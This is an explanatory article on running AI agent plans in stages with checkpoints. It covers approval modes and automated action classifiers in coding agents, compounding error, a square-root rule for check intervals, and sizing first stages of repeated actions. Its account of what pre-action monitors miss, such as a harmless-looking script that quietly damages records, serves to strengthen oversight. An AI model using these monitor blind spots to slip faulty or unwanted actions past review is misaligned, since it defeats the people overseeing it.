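# Running an AI agent's plan in stages, with points where it can be stopped

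## What it means to run an agent's plan in stages

Staged execution means running a long task in parts, with a pause after each part at which a person or a program can stop the rest. The alternative is to let the task run to the end and then check the outcome. Software companies face this choice when they release an update, and railway engineers face a similar one when they decide how often to inspect a track. It also arises with AI agents, which can take thousands of actions on a computer with nobody at the keyboard. Staging takes time and attention. It can limit the damage when something goes wrong, but only under certain conditions, and otherwise the pauses only delay the task.

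### Agents, tool calls and plans

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and gives running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents as examples of actions. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The agent's language model produces the tool's name and inputs, then ordinary software executes the request and returns the result to the model, which produces the next request. With a tool that writes to a database, a model can change a customer's address in the record instead of only drafting the correction.

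Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs input from a person. In its example, a user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might pause and offer to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

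A plan is the sequence of steps that leads to the goal. It may be complete before the first action or develop one step at a time. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) compares the two designs. In the step-by-step design, called ReAct (for "reason" and "act"), the model chooses one action and receives the result before choosing the next. In the plan-then-execute design, a planner, usually a large language model, writes out all the steps as a numbered list, a structured data file or a graph of which steps depend on which. An executor, which can be a smaller model or plain code, then works through them.

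The difference matters for staging because a written plan allows a person or a second model to inspect the steps in advance and decide where the pauses should fall. A step-by-step agent has no such plan, so its pauses have to depend on something else, such as the number of actions so far or the kind of action that comes next. However, if a written plan is flawed and the system has no way to revise it, the executor follows it anyway.

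One tool call can carry out many actions. An action is a single operation on the systems around the model, such as editing a record or sending an email. To edit 10,000 records, an agent can call a database tool 10,000 times, or it can write a short script and run it with one call. Both methods take 10,000 actions, but a person who approves each call sees 10,000 requests with the first and one with the second.

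### Four ways to run a plan

A person can approve the plan once and let the agent run all of it in a single batch. A single batch is a whole plan, or all repetitions of an action, run with no check before the end. In the Plan Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the agent presents its intended steps, and the user can edit, accept or reject them before any of the changes happen. Anthropic argues that users mostly want to judge the overall strategy, and that they sometimes tune out repeated prompts about single actions. However, the agent can still make mistakes when it carries out a sound plan. For example, "Convert all telephone numbers to the international format" is a reasonable step to approve, but the conversion code may contain errors.

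At the other extreme, a person approves every action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Exposure is the number of actions that an agent completes before anyone could have noticed a fault and stopped it. With approval for every action, exposure is zero if the reviewer recognises a bad action on sight. But at five seconds each, 10,000 approvals would take nearly fourteen hours, and people start approving out of habit long before that.

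Between these extremes, the agent can pause at chosen checkpoints, where it waits until a person or a monitor lets it continue. (Programmers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of a system's state.) A monitor is an automatic system that scores or classifies an agent's actions and can halt the agent before it takes the remaining ones. The part of the plan between two checkpoints is a stage. A checkpoint can come after a set number of actions, at a natural break in the work, or before a particular kind of action. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend waiting for human approval before any critical or irreversible step, such as a payment or a write to a live database. A check before an action can examine only what is about to happen, while a check after a stage can examine what did happen, for instance by comparing the edited records with the originals.

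The last option is to let the agent run freely while someone watches and can interrupt. When nothing goes wrong, this is as fast as a single batch. The protection depends on the watcher's attention. If the agent takes ten actions a second, a ten-second lapse lets a hundred actions through. Opinions differ on how much this supervision is worth. Anthropic holds that effective oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, object that a user with only an interrupt button gets no cue about when to look. Catching errors as they happen then requires constant watching, which removes much of the benefit of handing over the task.

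Many systems combine these methods. When accepting a plan in Claude Code, for example, a user can choose to have a monitor review the agent's actions or to approve each edit personally.

### Dependent steps and repeated actions

In a plan of dependent steps, each step builds on the results of earlier ones, so an early error spoils what follows. Zhou and colleagues saw an agent whose activity list recorded a click on July 4th as the start date while the screen showed July 9th. If the agent then booked a hotel, a taxi and a restaurant table for the trip, they would all be for the wrong days, even if it made each booking flawlessly. The later the error is found, the more work is lost, because someone has to find the first wrong step and the agent has to redo everything that depended on it. In Zhou and colleagues' formal model, the work counts as correct after a given step only if every step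 up to that point was correct.

In a repeated action, the agent applies one operation to many targets, such as sending a notice to every subscriber or correcting a field in every customer record. The targets do not depend on one another, so damage to one record leaves the others untouched. But the same code or instruction handles every target, so the first few hundred results are evidence about the thousands still to come. The first stage is therefore a sample, and the statistics of sampling apply to it. The first steps of a trip plan show much less about later ones, since a successful flight search is little evidence that the agent will fill in a hotel's payment form correctly.

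Repair also differs between repeated actions and chains of dependent steps. Rollback means restoring the state that existed before an action. After a faulty repeated action, it is often enough to restore only the damaged targets, provided that someone can identify them. After an error in a chain of dependent steps, the rollback has to restore the state from before the error.

Real tasks often combine dependent steps with repeated actions. An agent may export a customer list, match it against another source, correct thousands of entries and then write to the customers concerned. Each step depends on earlier ones, and the last two consist of a repeated action. Whoever stages such a plan has to decide where to pause between steps and how to divide the repetitions within them. Repetitions within a single step can also affect one another. An agent that fills a shopping cart from a list repeats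 the same operation for each item, but if it misreads an instruction at the first item, it may make the same mistake with all the others.

### An example with 10,000 records

An imaginary task helps to compare different ways of staging numerically. An agent must correct 10,000 customer records, at ten a second, and its method may have a fault that damages 2% of the records it touches. For example, the agent might be putting telephone numbers into a uniform format, with a fault that drops any extensions. If one customer in fifty has an extension, and these customers are scattered through the list, 98% of the records come out right and the rest lose information.

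As a single batch, the job takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the fault is present, the agent damages a record every five seconds on average, or about 200 before anyone looks. If someone halts the run after *n* records, the expected damage is 0.02 × *n* records, and the halt prevents damage to another 0.02 × (10,000 − *n*). Halting after 500 records, at fifty seconds, leaves about 10 damaged records and prevents damage to about 190 more. If the fault is absent, the halt only delays the job.

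For staging to reduce the damage, four things have to be true at once.

Running the plan in stages helps only if the harm shows early. If the customers with extensions were all at the end of the list, the first stage would look perfect. It would also look perfect if no one noticed the damage until weeks later, when a salesperson tried to call one of them.

A check has to detect the harm. A test that only confirms that the database accepted each edit would pass every damaged record. A check can fail by letting a run continue after something has gone wrong (a missed fault) or by stopping a run that would have gone well (a false halt).

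The stop has to take effect in time to limit the damage. If someone spots the problem but needs five minutes to reach the person with access to the system, the running script will process another 3,000 records and damage about 60 of them. When a single command deletes a whole database, there may be no chance to stop it partway through.

Finally, the remaining actions have to be worth preventing. A halt after 9,500 records leaves only about 10 untouched. Even an early halt is worth little if a complete backup can be restored in a minute, but it is worth a great deal if each further action sends a customer a message that nobody can retract.

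Later sections examine these four conditions in turn.

### How agent products handled the choice in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Zhou and colleagues tried out tasks on nine agent systems: Layla, Pokee, CrewAI, Flowith, Genspark, Manus, Browser Use, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's computer-use feature. Such an agent typically works on a remote desktop, where it receives screenshots at intervals and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes. Most of the systems ran the whole task without interruption, and the user confirmed the result only at the end. Agents paused when they could not continue, for example because they lacked a password or payment details, but not to let the user confirm the work so far. All nine let the user look back over the run, through a clickable list of steps, a slider or a plain replay of the screenshots. These records help a user find errors after the agent has taken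 all its actions. Zhou and colleagues then ran an experiment on confirmation during the run, which bears on how far apart checks should be.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, found more variety. It documented 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025, relying on public information and correspondence with developers instead of tests. It places each product on a scale of the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Command-line agents required explicit confirmation of sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Browser agents generally required confirmation only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying, and two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no easy way to step in once the task had begun. Five products offered some form of live monitoring.

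Twenty of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four that could act autonomously documented none, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The index also qualifies the findings on the nine systems, since ChatGPT agent did require approval for sensitive operations such as a checkout. The type of action triggers this checkpoint, which involves no review of the earlier steps.

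In 2026, developers of coding agents began to replace human approval with automated monitoring. In March, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The same announcement introduced auto mode, in which a separate model, called a classifier, reviews actions before they run and sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most paid plans in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

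In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, and by late November auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode. Because nobody is present to answer a prompt, any call that needs approval fails unless the developer has arranged for it beforehand. Anthropic still advises users to review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

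OpenAI took a similar step with its coding agent Codex, but did not change the default. Codex works inside a sandbox, a boundary that limits which files and network connections it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that until April 2026 users chose between approving frequent requests to cross that boundary and removing it. Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions. After a refusal, the main agent has to find a materially safer route or stop and consult the user. In September 2026, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") still recommended the mode in which a person answers the requests as the starting point for most tasks, and users of the desktop app had to enable Auto-review in the settings. Cursor,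 the maker of a rival coding tool, also runs a small classifier before a tool call executes, with instructions to be more lenient where the security stakes are lower.

All three reviewers judge a proposed action before it runs. This works well for a command that would delete a database, because the danger is visible in the command. But a script that rewrites telephone numbers, as the user requested, looks harmless, so a reviewer has little reason to block it even if it will damage one record in fifty. To catch that fault, someone has to run part of the job and inspect the results before running the rest.

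## How far an agent should run between checks

The more steps an agent takes without a check, the more likely it is that one of them has gone wrong. In a chain of dependent steps, the success rates multiply, an effect known as compounding error. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes two steps correctly 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and ten steps about 35% of the time. More accurate agents have the same problem on longer tasks. At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to about 37% after 100 steps, and at 99.9% it falls to about the same level after 1,000.

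The best interval between checks balances the reviewer effort wasted by checking too often against the agent work wasted by checking too rarely. A short formula gives a good estimate of this interval.

### When steps are not independent

The 35% figure is based on the assumption that each step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This assumption fails for real agents in several ways.

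Agents sometimes repair their own errors, so a chain of steps can succeed even if one of them is wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. In 11 of those 88, the annotators had marked an earlier step than the language model did. In most of these 11, the step they marked was a real error, but the agents had repaired it, and a different error caused the run to fail.

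An uncorrected error can also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers and add them to a running total each turn. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because models made more errors when they could see their own earlier ones. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a good deal, but asking it to verify its own work did not solve the problem. According to Serval's summary of the study in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same weakness, but letting a model reason before it answered removed it. For models with the weakness, a check that finds an error and clears it from the agent's history should prevent some later errors.

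It is less clear whether the chance of failure rises or falls over the course of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that it might be roughly constant. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. With a half-life of one hour, it would complete 50% of the tasks that take a person one hour and 25% of those that take two. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

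However, the success rates behind this conclusion can mislead because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the steps in half of its tasks and 20% in the other half. Over all tasks, it fails 10.5% of first steps. By the eleventh step, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the failure rate among the surviving runs is only about 3%, although no task has become easier. Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that success curves of the usual kind can never rule out a rising failure rate within tasks.

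Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Ruiqi Zhao analysed two sets of such runs from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. For the five strongest models in the older set, the rate appeared to rise, under assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take people.

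Errors that ruin a run tend to come early. In the runs that Wang and colleagues could compare with human labels, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through. This does not prove that agents become more reliable later, because a constant error rate would also produce mostly early first errors. At a rate of 20% per step over twenty steps, about 60% of first errors would fall within the first four steps.

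### A rule for the interval

Suppose an agent takes a long series of actions and someone checks the work after every *k* of them. Let *c* be the money or time spent on one check, and *λ* (lambda) the chance that an action introduces an error. Let *h* be the harm from each action the agent takes between an error and the next check. This harm can be money lost or time spent redoing the work.

Spread over *k* actions, the check costs *c*/*k* per action. The chance of an error somewhere in the interval is about *λk*, as long as this number is small. The error is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so on average *k*/2 actions follow it before the check, and they do *hk*/2 of harm. The expected harm per interval is therefore *λk* × *hk*/2. Dividing by *k* gives the harm per action, and adding the cost of the check gives the total:

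cost per action ≈ *c*/*k* + *λhk*/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. To find the minimum, set the derivative, −*c*/*k*² + *λh*/2, to zero. The best interval is then

*k* = √(2*c* / *λh*)

The two terms are equal at this interval, so if more is lost to errors than to checks, the checks are too far apart.

Suppose a check costs $2, one action in a thousand introduces an error, and each action after an error does $4 of harm. The best interval is √(4 / 0.004) = √1,000, or about 32 actions. Checks and harm then each cost about 6.3 cents per action, or about 13 cents in total. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour, $2 buys two minutes of review, so 1,000 actions would need about an hour.

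Without any checks, a run of 1,000 actions costs about $1.47 per action, more than eleven times as much. No error occurs in 37% of such runs, but on average about 368 of the actions follow an error, and each of those does $4 of harm. (The formula would give $2, but it no longer applies because *λk* has reached 1.) Checking after every action costs even more, at $2 per action.

The interval does not have to be exact. Checking after 16 or 64 actions instead of 32 raises the cost by only 25%, to about $0.16 per action. The true error rate is hard to know in advance, but because the interval depends on its square root, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two. For the same reason, checks should come twice as often in parts of the plan where the agent errs four times as often.

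### Fifty years of saving long computations

The square-root rule comes from mainframe computing in the 1970s, when a failure could destroy hours of work and operators regularly saved the state of a running job. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, complained that operators chose the interval between saves by rules of thumb with no substantial justification, and derived the best interval as the square root of 2 × the time needed to save × the average time between failures. At one IBM installation, a save took 15 seconds and failures came nearly 15 hours apart, so the best interval was about 21 minutes. A mainframe failure destroyed the work done since the last save, whereas an agent's error spoils the work done from the error until the next check, but the average loss is half an interval in both cases.

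*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) examines how accurate Young's simple rule is. In its simulations of a 500-hour computation, each save took five minutes. With failures a day apart, Young's rule gives an interval of 120 minutes and Daly's more exact formula gives 117. With failures only 15 minutes apart, the two give about 12 and 9 minutes. Young's rule assumes that failures occur, on average, halfway through an interval, but when they are this frequent, few intervals finish and most failures come before the halfway point.

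Daly also found that the time needed to restart after a failure does not affect the best interval. Similarly, if repairing an agent's error takes the same amount of work however often the agent is checked, that work does not affect the best interval between checks, because checking more often would not reduce it.

Engineers have used Young's formula for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). On today's large systems, a save takes several minutes but runs mostly in the background, and only the few seconds that delay the computation count as overhead.

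An agent's errors often go unnoticed for a while, whereas Young assumed that operators notice a failure at once. In Wang and colleagues' runs, an error typically took two-thirds of the run to become visible in the result. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies the equivalent problem in supercomputers, where a flipped bit can corrupt a calculation without stopping it. The saved copies may then contain the error too.

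In one scenario from Aupy and colleagues, a machine runs a ten-day job and keeps the last three saved copies of its state. When saving and recovery take ten minutes each, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk of having to start again from the beginning is 1 in 2,617. When they take one minute each, the best interval drops to less than 35 minutes. The three copies then cover a much shorter period, and the risk that an error goes unnoticed until all of them contain it rises to about 1 in 2. Their solution was to verify the state immediately before saving it. Similarly, frequent backups of a database that an agent is editing are of little use unless a check has shown that at least one of them is sound.

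### What the rule leaves out

The most important assumption is that the check is perfect, with no missed errors or false halts. Real reviewers and monitors are less reliable, as later sections show. If each check missed one error in five at random, the best interval in the example would shrink from 32 actions to about 26.

The rule also assumes that a check takes the same effort however many actions it covers. If reviewing 32 actions took 32 times as long as reviewing one, longer intervals would save no effort. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zelin Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best interval in that case is a single step. So *c* should include only the effort that every check requires regardless of how many actions it covers, such as the reviewer having to recall the task after being interrupted.

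Another assumption is that each action after an error does the same amount of harm. This fits an agent that damages one record after another, but not a plan in which nearly all the possible harm would come from one irreversible payment.

Finally, the rule assumes that the agent can get back on track after a check. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping condition, so the agent would probably have repeated it. A check therefore has to lead to a fix for the cause of an error as well as its effects.

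Zelin Zhao and colleagues tested a version of the rule on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 calculations with 16-digit numbers, each starting from the previous result. It got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly, close to the 45 expected when that error rate compounds over 16 steps. In the runs with checks, a program tested the result after every *k* steps, and if it was wrong, the model repeated all *k*. Each error therefore meant redoing the whole interval instead of half of it on average. This removes the 2 from the formula, so the best interval is roughly √(*c*/*λ*), with *c* measured in calls to the model.

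The theory correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would need the fewest calls: 4 steps when a check counted as one call, 8 steps when it counted as four, and a single check at the end when it counted as sixteen. When a check counted as one call, the formula gives about 34 calls per chain for checking every step, 24 for checking every fourth step and 38 for checking only at the end. The measured figure for every fourth step was 24.2. The predictions held even though the error rate varied sharply between points in the chains, contrary to the theory's assumptions. However, the tests used arithmetic, which can be checked perfectly, unlike most of an agent's work.

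Checking an agent when it shows signs of trouble can work better than checking at fixed intervals. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) gave a programming agent advice from a stronger model, either every five steps or only when simple rules detected trouble, such as the agent repeating the same action. With DeepSeek-V3 as its model, the agent resolved 22% of a set of software issues without advice, 29% with advice every five steps and 34% with advice triggered by the rules. With two other models, the triggered advice was ahead by about two and three percentage points.

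One run shows how a fixed interval can fail. The agent found the bug at step 10, but the adviser wrongly told it to keep looking. By the time the next advice came, after step 15, the agent had already decided to give up. However, the system with triggered advice could also block an action before it ran, so better timing may not explain the whole difference.

### A model of the reviewer's time

Zhou and colleagues developed a more detailed model for tasks in which a person does the checking. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including travel planning and image editing. Most followed the same routine. They confirmed whether the result looked right and, if it did not, went through the steps from the beginning to diagnose the problem. They then told the agent how to correct the first wrong step, and the agent redid everything from there. All 40 runs included a confirmation,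 35 a diagnosis and 33 a correction. In five runs, participants failed to identify an error.

The model calculates the expected time to complete the whole task correctly. Suppose that the last check showed that everything up to step *i* was right, and that the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(all right) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

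The sum runs over every step *m* between the two checks, from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*j*) is the expected time still needed after step *j* if all later checks are in the best places. The user always spends time on the confirmation. If all steps since the last check are right, only *V*(*j*) remains. If the first error is at step *m*, the user inspects steps *i* + 1 to *m* one at a time and explains the mistake. The agent then redoes steps *m* to *j*, and the run continues from *m* − 1, the last step the user knows is right.

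The probability that the first error after a check is at the third step, for instance, is the product of the first two steps' success rates and the third step's failure rate. The time it takes to correct an error does not affect where the checks should go, because the user has to explain every error sooner or later. Restart time drops out of Daly's formula in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues find the best schedule with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones first and reusing the answers. The program starts at the end of the plan, where a check is required, and works backwards. For each step, it compares every possible place for the next check and records the one with the lowest expected time. A 16-step plan with a final check allows 32,768 schedules, but the program evaluates only 136 pairs of steps.

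The worked example has five steps, with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 5. By the formula, the task then takes about 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 with a check after every step and 9.7 with a single check at the end.

The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable. There is a 49% chance that both are right, a 30% chance that the first is wrong, and a 21% chance that only the second is wrong. Finding the error and redoing the work takes three units in either case. If only the second step was wrong, the user now knows that the first is right, and the best place for the next check moves to after step 3. The schedule therefore depends on what each check finds.

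### The experiment with 48 users

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task: filling an online shopping cart, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The agent followed a script rather than running a real model. The script had fixed timing and included errors that real agents had made in earlier trials, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. The researchers could therefore give each participant the same kind of task twice, with the error in the same place, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

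To calculate the schedules, the researchers assumed an accuracy per step of 87.5% for the eight-step shopping task, 91% for the twelve-step image editing task and 93% for the sixteen-step Overcooked task. At these rates, an agent would complete each task without an error only about a third of the time.

Intermediate checks reduced participants' average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. The reduction was 17% in shopping, 16% in Overcooked and 7% in image editing. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to consider the most recent steps. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less time redoing steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most also disagreed that the additional checks disrupted their work.

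Intermediate checks reduced the total time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. A check soon after an early error saves the agent from redoing almost the entire task. A check after a late error prevents little rework, and by then the user has already spent time on checks that found nothing. The average saving of 13.54% therefore depends on where the researchers placed the errors, and it could be larger if errors usually enter as early as Wang and colleagues found.

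However, the average included only pairs of runs that contained an error. Each participant also had one run without an error, so that they would not expect one every time, but the comparison excluded it. When nothing goes wrong, intermediate checks only add time. An agent that usually succeeds would therefore gain less from them than the experiment suggests.

Most of the benefit of checks seems to come from choosing roughly the right number, which fits the square-root rule's tolerance for error. In a separate computer simulation, Zhou and colleagues placed checks at random and varied how many there were. Very few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and very many took up too much of the user's time. Their own schedule was only slightly better than random placement with the best number of checks. The comparison with a single check at the end therefore does not show that the precise schedule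 matters.

### Fewer errors, more harm

The experiment measured the accuracy of agents from 2025, and more recent models can be much more reliable, at least on some kinds of step. Zelin Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems, in which each answer fed into the next problem. When the model worked through a whole chain in a single call, it got the final answer right in 65 of 70 cases. If errors were independent, that would be about 99.5% accuracy per problem.

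Zhou and colleagues calculated how their schedules would change with accuracy on a 16-step image-editing task. At 70% accuracy per step or less, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step. Above 80% the number of checks drops quickly, and at 99% only the final one remains. The square-root rule gives a similar answer. A confirmation took ten seconds in this calculation, inspecting a step took three and redoing one took ten. After an error, the user inspects about half of the interval and the agent redoes the other half, so *h* is about 13 seconds. The best interval is then about 4 steps at 91% accuracy and about 12 at 99%, where stopping a 16-step task partway is no longer worthwhile.

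This result depends on counting only time. In the experiment, an error added a few minutes of work at worst. An agent with access to a company's customers or bank account can do much more damage, and people are likely to give more reliable agents more access. In the square-root rule, the error rate and the harm matter only as a product. The table shows the best interval when a check costs $2.

| Errors per 10,000 actions | Harm per action after an error | Best interval | Cost per action |
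|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 | 10 actions | $0.40 |
| 10 | $4 | 32 actions | $0.13 |
| 1 | $4 | 100 actions | $0.04 |
| 1 | $40 | 32 actions | $0.13 |
| 1 | $400 | 10 actions | $0.40 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can run about three times as far between checks. If each error also does ten times as much harm, the interval returns to its original length, and if each does a hundred times as much, the more reliable agent needs more frequent checks than the old one did. Cheaper checks also shorten the interval. If an automatic test costing two cents could replace the $2 review in the original example, the best interval would be about three actions, and the total cost would fall from 13 cents per action to just over one.

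The harm can also vary within a single plan. The same agent might reasonably take 100 actions in a row on a test copy of a database and only 10 on the real one. For a single dangerous action, the interval matters less than having a check directly before it. That check is worthwhile if the chance that the action is wrong, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of the check. If a check costs $2 and one action in 10,000 is wrong, the check is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $20,000. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of their model could make such checks mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

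## How large the first stage should be when one action is repeated

The square-root rule assumes a known error rate. When an agent is about to apply one operation to thousands of targets, the main uncertainty is whether the method has a fault at all, and the first stage tests for one. A larger first stage is more likely to reveal a fault, but it also lets a faulty method damage more targets before anyone checks.

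### What a clean first stage proves

If a fault damages a share *p* of all targets at random, a single action goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* actions in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* actions is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A fault that ruins half of all records has a 99.9% chance of showing in the first ten. The fault in the customer-record example, which damages 2% of records, has only an 18% chance of showing in the first ten and an 87% chance of showing in the first 100. The chance reaches 95% at 149 records.

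The same formula also gives an upper bound on the fault rate after a clean stage. The usual bound is the rate at which a stage would have only a 5% chance of being clean. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of 26% after 10 clean records, about 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. Statisticians use the shortcut 3/*n*, called the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for any level of confidence.

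If the first hundred records are clean, a fault affecting more than 3% of records would probably have appeared. A rarer fault could still affect up to 300 records in a run of 10,000, and the clean result does not make it 95% likely that the method is sound.

The rule is common in drug safety. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators require it for side effects that never occurred in a trial. For example, the plan in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* was to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence.

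*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any report of zero side effects: how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The same questions apply to an agent's first stage. If a check recognises only half of the damaged records, 100 clean results provide about as much evidence as 50 from a perfect check.

The rule of three treats all faults alike, but a developer who repairs each fault as it appears may instead want to know how likely the next run is to fail in a way nobody has seen before. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* and tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model had identified the failures, which fell into 538 kinds. At the start, the chance that a session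 would show a new kind of failure was about 15%, and it fell slowly. The test needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance was below 10%.

By the rule of three, thirty sessions without a failure would have been enough to give the same bound. But some sessions did have failures, and new kinds kept appearing. The test also doesn't account for how much harm a failure does, so it gives a rare, disastrous kind the same weight as a rare, trivial one.

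### Why stages usually grow

Suppose the agent corrects the 10,000 records in stages of 10, 100, 1,000 and 8,890, and a check after each stage finds every damaged record. If the method has the 2% fault, the run has an 18% chance of halting after the first 10 records and an 89% chance of halting by the second check, after 110 records. In nearly all the remaining cases, it halts after 1,110. On average, the agent damages 4 records, compared with 200 in a single batch.

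If the method is sound, the job needs three pauses. However, 1,110 clean records only lower the upper bound on the fault rate to 0.27%. At that rate, the final stage would damage about 24 records.

The table compares this plan with others. It shows the average number of damaged records for three faults of different frequency, again with perfect checks and a halt at the first check that finds any damage. (A rule that tolerates a few errors needs tests that allow for repeated looks at the data, which the next section covers.)

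| Stages | Pauses if nothing goes wrong | Damage from a 20% fault | Damage from a 2% fault | Damage from a 0.2% fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single batch | 0 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 10, then 1,000, then the rest | 2 | 23 | 17 | 4.4 |
| 10, 100, 1,000, then the rest | 3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 10, 20, 40 and so on, doubling | 9 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 every time | 999 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

When each stage is ten times the size of the last, all three faults do about the same amount of damage. A fault that affects one record in 50 typically shows up after about 50 records, and one that affects one in 500 after about 500. With the rarer fault, the agent processes ten times as many records before the halt but damages a tenth as large a share of them. The main reason to grow stages by a constant factor is that nobody has to guess in advance how common the fault will be.

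Stages of equal size waste pauses, because ten more clean records are good evidence after the first ten but add almost none after the first 1,000. Jumping from 10 records to 1,000 avoids only one pause compared with tenfold growth, but the 2% fault then damages four times as many records. Doubling the stage size each time spares about two more records from damage than tenfold growth does, but adds six pauses. The extra pauses would not be worthwhile for telephone numbers that someone can restore from a backup, but they might be for payments.

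The size of the first stage matters most for the worst faults. If the agent ruins every record it touches, it will ruin every record in the first stage, however carefully the later stages are planned. A sensible upper limit for the first stage is therefore the number of targets their owner could tolerate losing completely.

Constant growth is riskier when actions affect one another. Google's *Testing for Reliability* sorts faults by order. In a first-order fault, the code is broken for some requests, so the harm grows in proportion to the traffic. In a second-order fault, one request damages data that a later request may use. An agent that wrongly merges customers with the same name has a second-order fault, because each mistake involves a pair of records. Ten records contain 45 pairs, and 1,000 contain almost 500,000.

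Ten times as many actions produce about ten times as many error reports from a first-order fault and about a hundred times as many from a second-order fault. Google considers most bugs first-order but advises catching the rest during the release, before they create a lot of work. For an agent, a jump in errors per action between two stages would be a reason to stop, even if the total number of errors were still small.

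### Setting the growth from a budget

A fixed growth factor ignores how well the early stages went. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, proposed a way to calculate the size of each stage from the results so far. They designed it for software releases in which some users receive a new version and others keep the old one for comparison. Their method is a batched bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly decides how many people get each option and learns from each batch of results. (The name comes from gamblers choosing between slot machines.)

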